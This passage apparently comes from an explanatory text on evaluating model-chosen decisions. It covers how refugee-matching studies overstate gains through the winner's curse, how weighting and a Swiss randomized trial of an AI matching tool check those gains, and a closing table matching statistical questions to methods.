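An interval for each person's outcome doesn't show how much better a set of decisions is than current practice. Bastani and colleagues found 55 *Management Science* papers that reported such gains. They started with 875 papers from a keyword search covering ten years, used a language model to narrow these to 111 based on titles and abstracts, and then checked the full texts. Of the 53 that relied on a model's predictions, 25 defended their results by citing the model's accuracy and 19 by citing its stability. Only nine reported confidence intervals for the gains, and none of the nine adjusted those intervals for the search for the best decisions.

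For their simulation, Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 artificial refugees and assigned another 1,000 to 43 places with fixed capacities. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal effect and an effect of the place. The two effects did not interact, so giving one refugee a better place only took that place from another. The type of model used in the original refugee-matching study produced the false gain of about 60%, and the two other types also predicted gains. Bastani and colleagues stress that this shows a fault in the evaluation and doesn't prove that real matching programmes are useless.

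*Inverse probability weighting* avoids the fault by using real outcomes. It counts only refugees who happened to go where the model would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. If past placements were random and their probabilities are known, the estimate is right on average. But it is very noisy because few refugees match. With 43 equally large places, only about 23 of 1,000 would.

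Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, responded by applying this check to the original American data, in which 33.7% of refugees had found work:

| Method | Estimated gain (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 13.2 | none given |
| Weighting alone | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Weighting combined with predictions | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
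| The same, with weights based on observed matches | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

They conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original result. The new estimates agree with it, but their intervals are wide enough to include a gain only a tenth as large.

The two teams also disagree about the effect of pulling predictions towards an average. Bansak and colleagues argue that this makes models underestimate differences between places, and so understate the gains. Bastani and colleagues prove that it can also create false gains. If a city suits most refugees but not a group that has rarely gone there, a model may rate the city too highly for that group and send more of its members there. Which effect is larger depends on the data.

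Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, a trial of a matching tool that members of their team had developed. Between 2020 and 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly gave each of about 2,000 refugee cases either the tool's recommended canton or one drawn at random under the same quotas. Neither the placement officers nor the refugees knew which method had produced the recommendation.

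Three years after placement, 44.8% of adults in the comparison group had jobs. The tool raised employment by 4.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 8.5), about two-fifths of the 11 points in an earlier Swiss estimate based on a model's predictions. The winner's curse is one possible reason for the shortfall. Others are that the trial imposed nationality quotas that the earlier estimate did not include, the tool had less information about each refugee, and the pandemic had changed the labour market.

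A fairer comparison uses the tool's predictions under the trial's rules. For refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, those predictions implied a gain of 3.0 points in the share of months worked, and the measured gain was 3.9. This suggests the predictions for that group were not inflated, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

### Which method fits which question

| Question | Method | Main requirement |
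|---|---|---|
| How can the average share of failures on shortlists be limited? | FDR control | Exchangeable past cases |
| How good are the chosen candidates likely to be, given their scores? | Shrinkage | The right distributions of quality and error |
| What share of this particular list is good? | Checking a random sample | A random draw and accurate checks |
| How good is the candidate with the best measurement? | Zoom, conditional or hybrid intervals | Measurements that are right on average, with known error sizes |
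| What outcome can the user expect from this selected candidate? | Selection-conditional intervals | Exchangeable past cases, enough of them similar to those selected |
| How can the average share of wrong intervals be limited? | FCR control | Exchangeable past cases |
| How much better are the new decisions than the old ones? | A randomised trial, or weighting of past outcomes | Random assignment, with enough cases |
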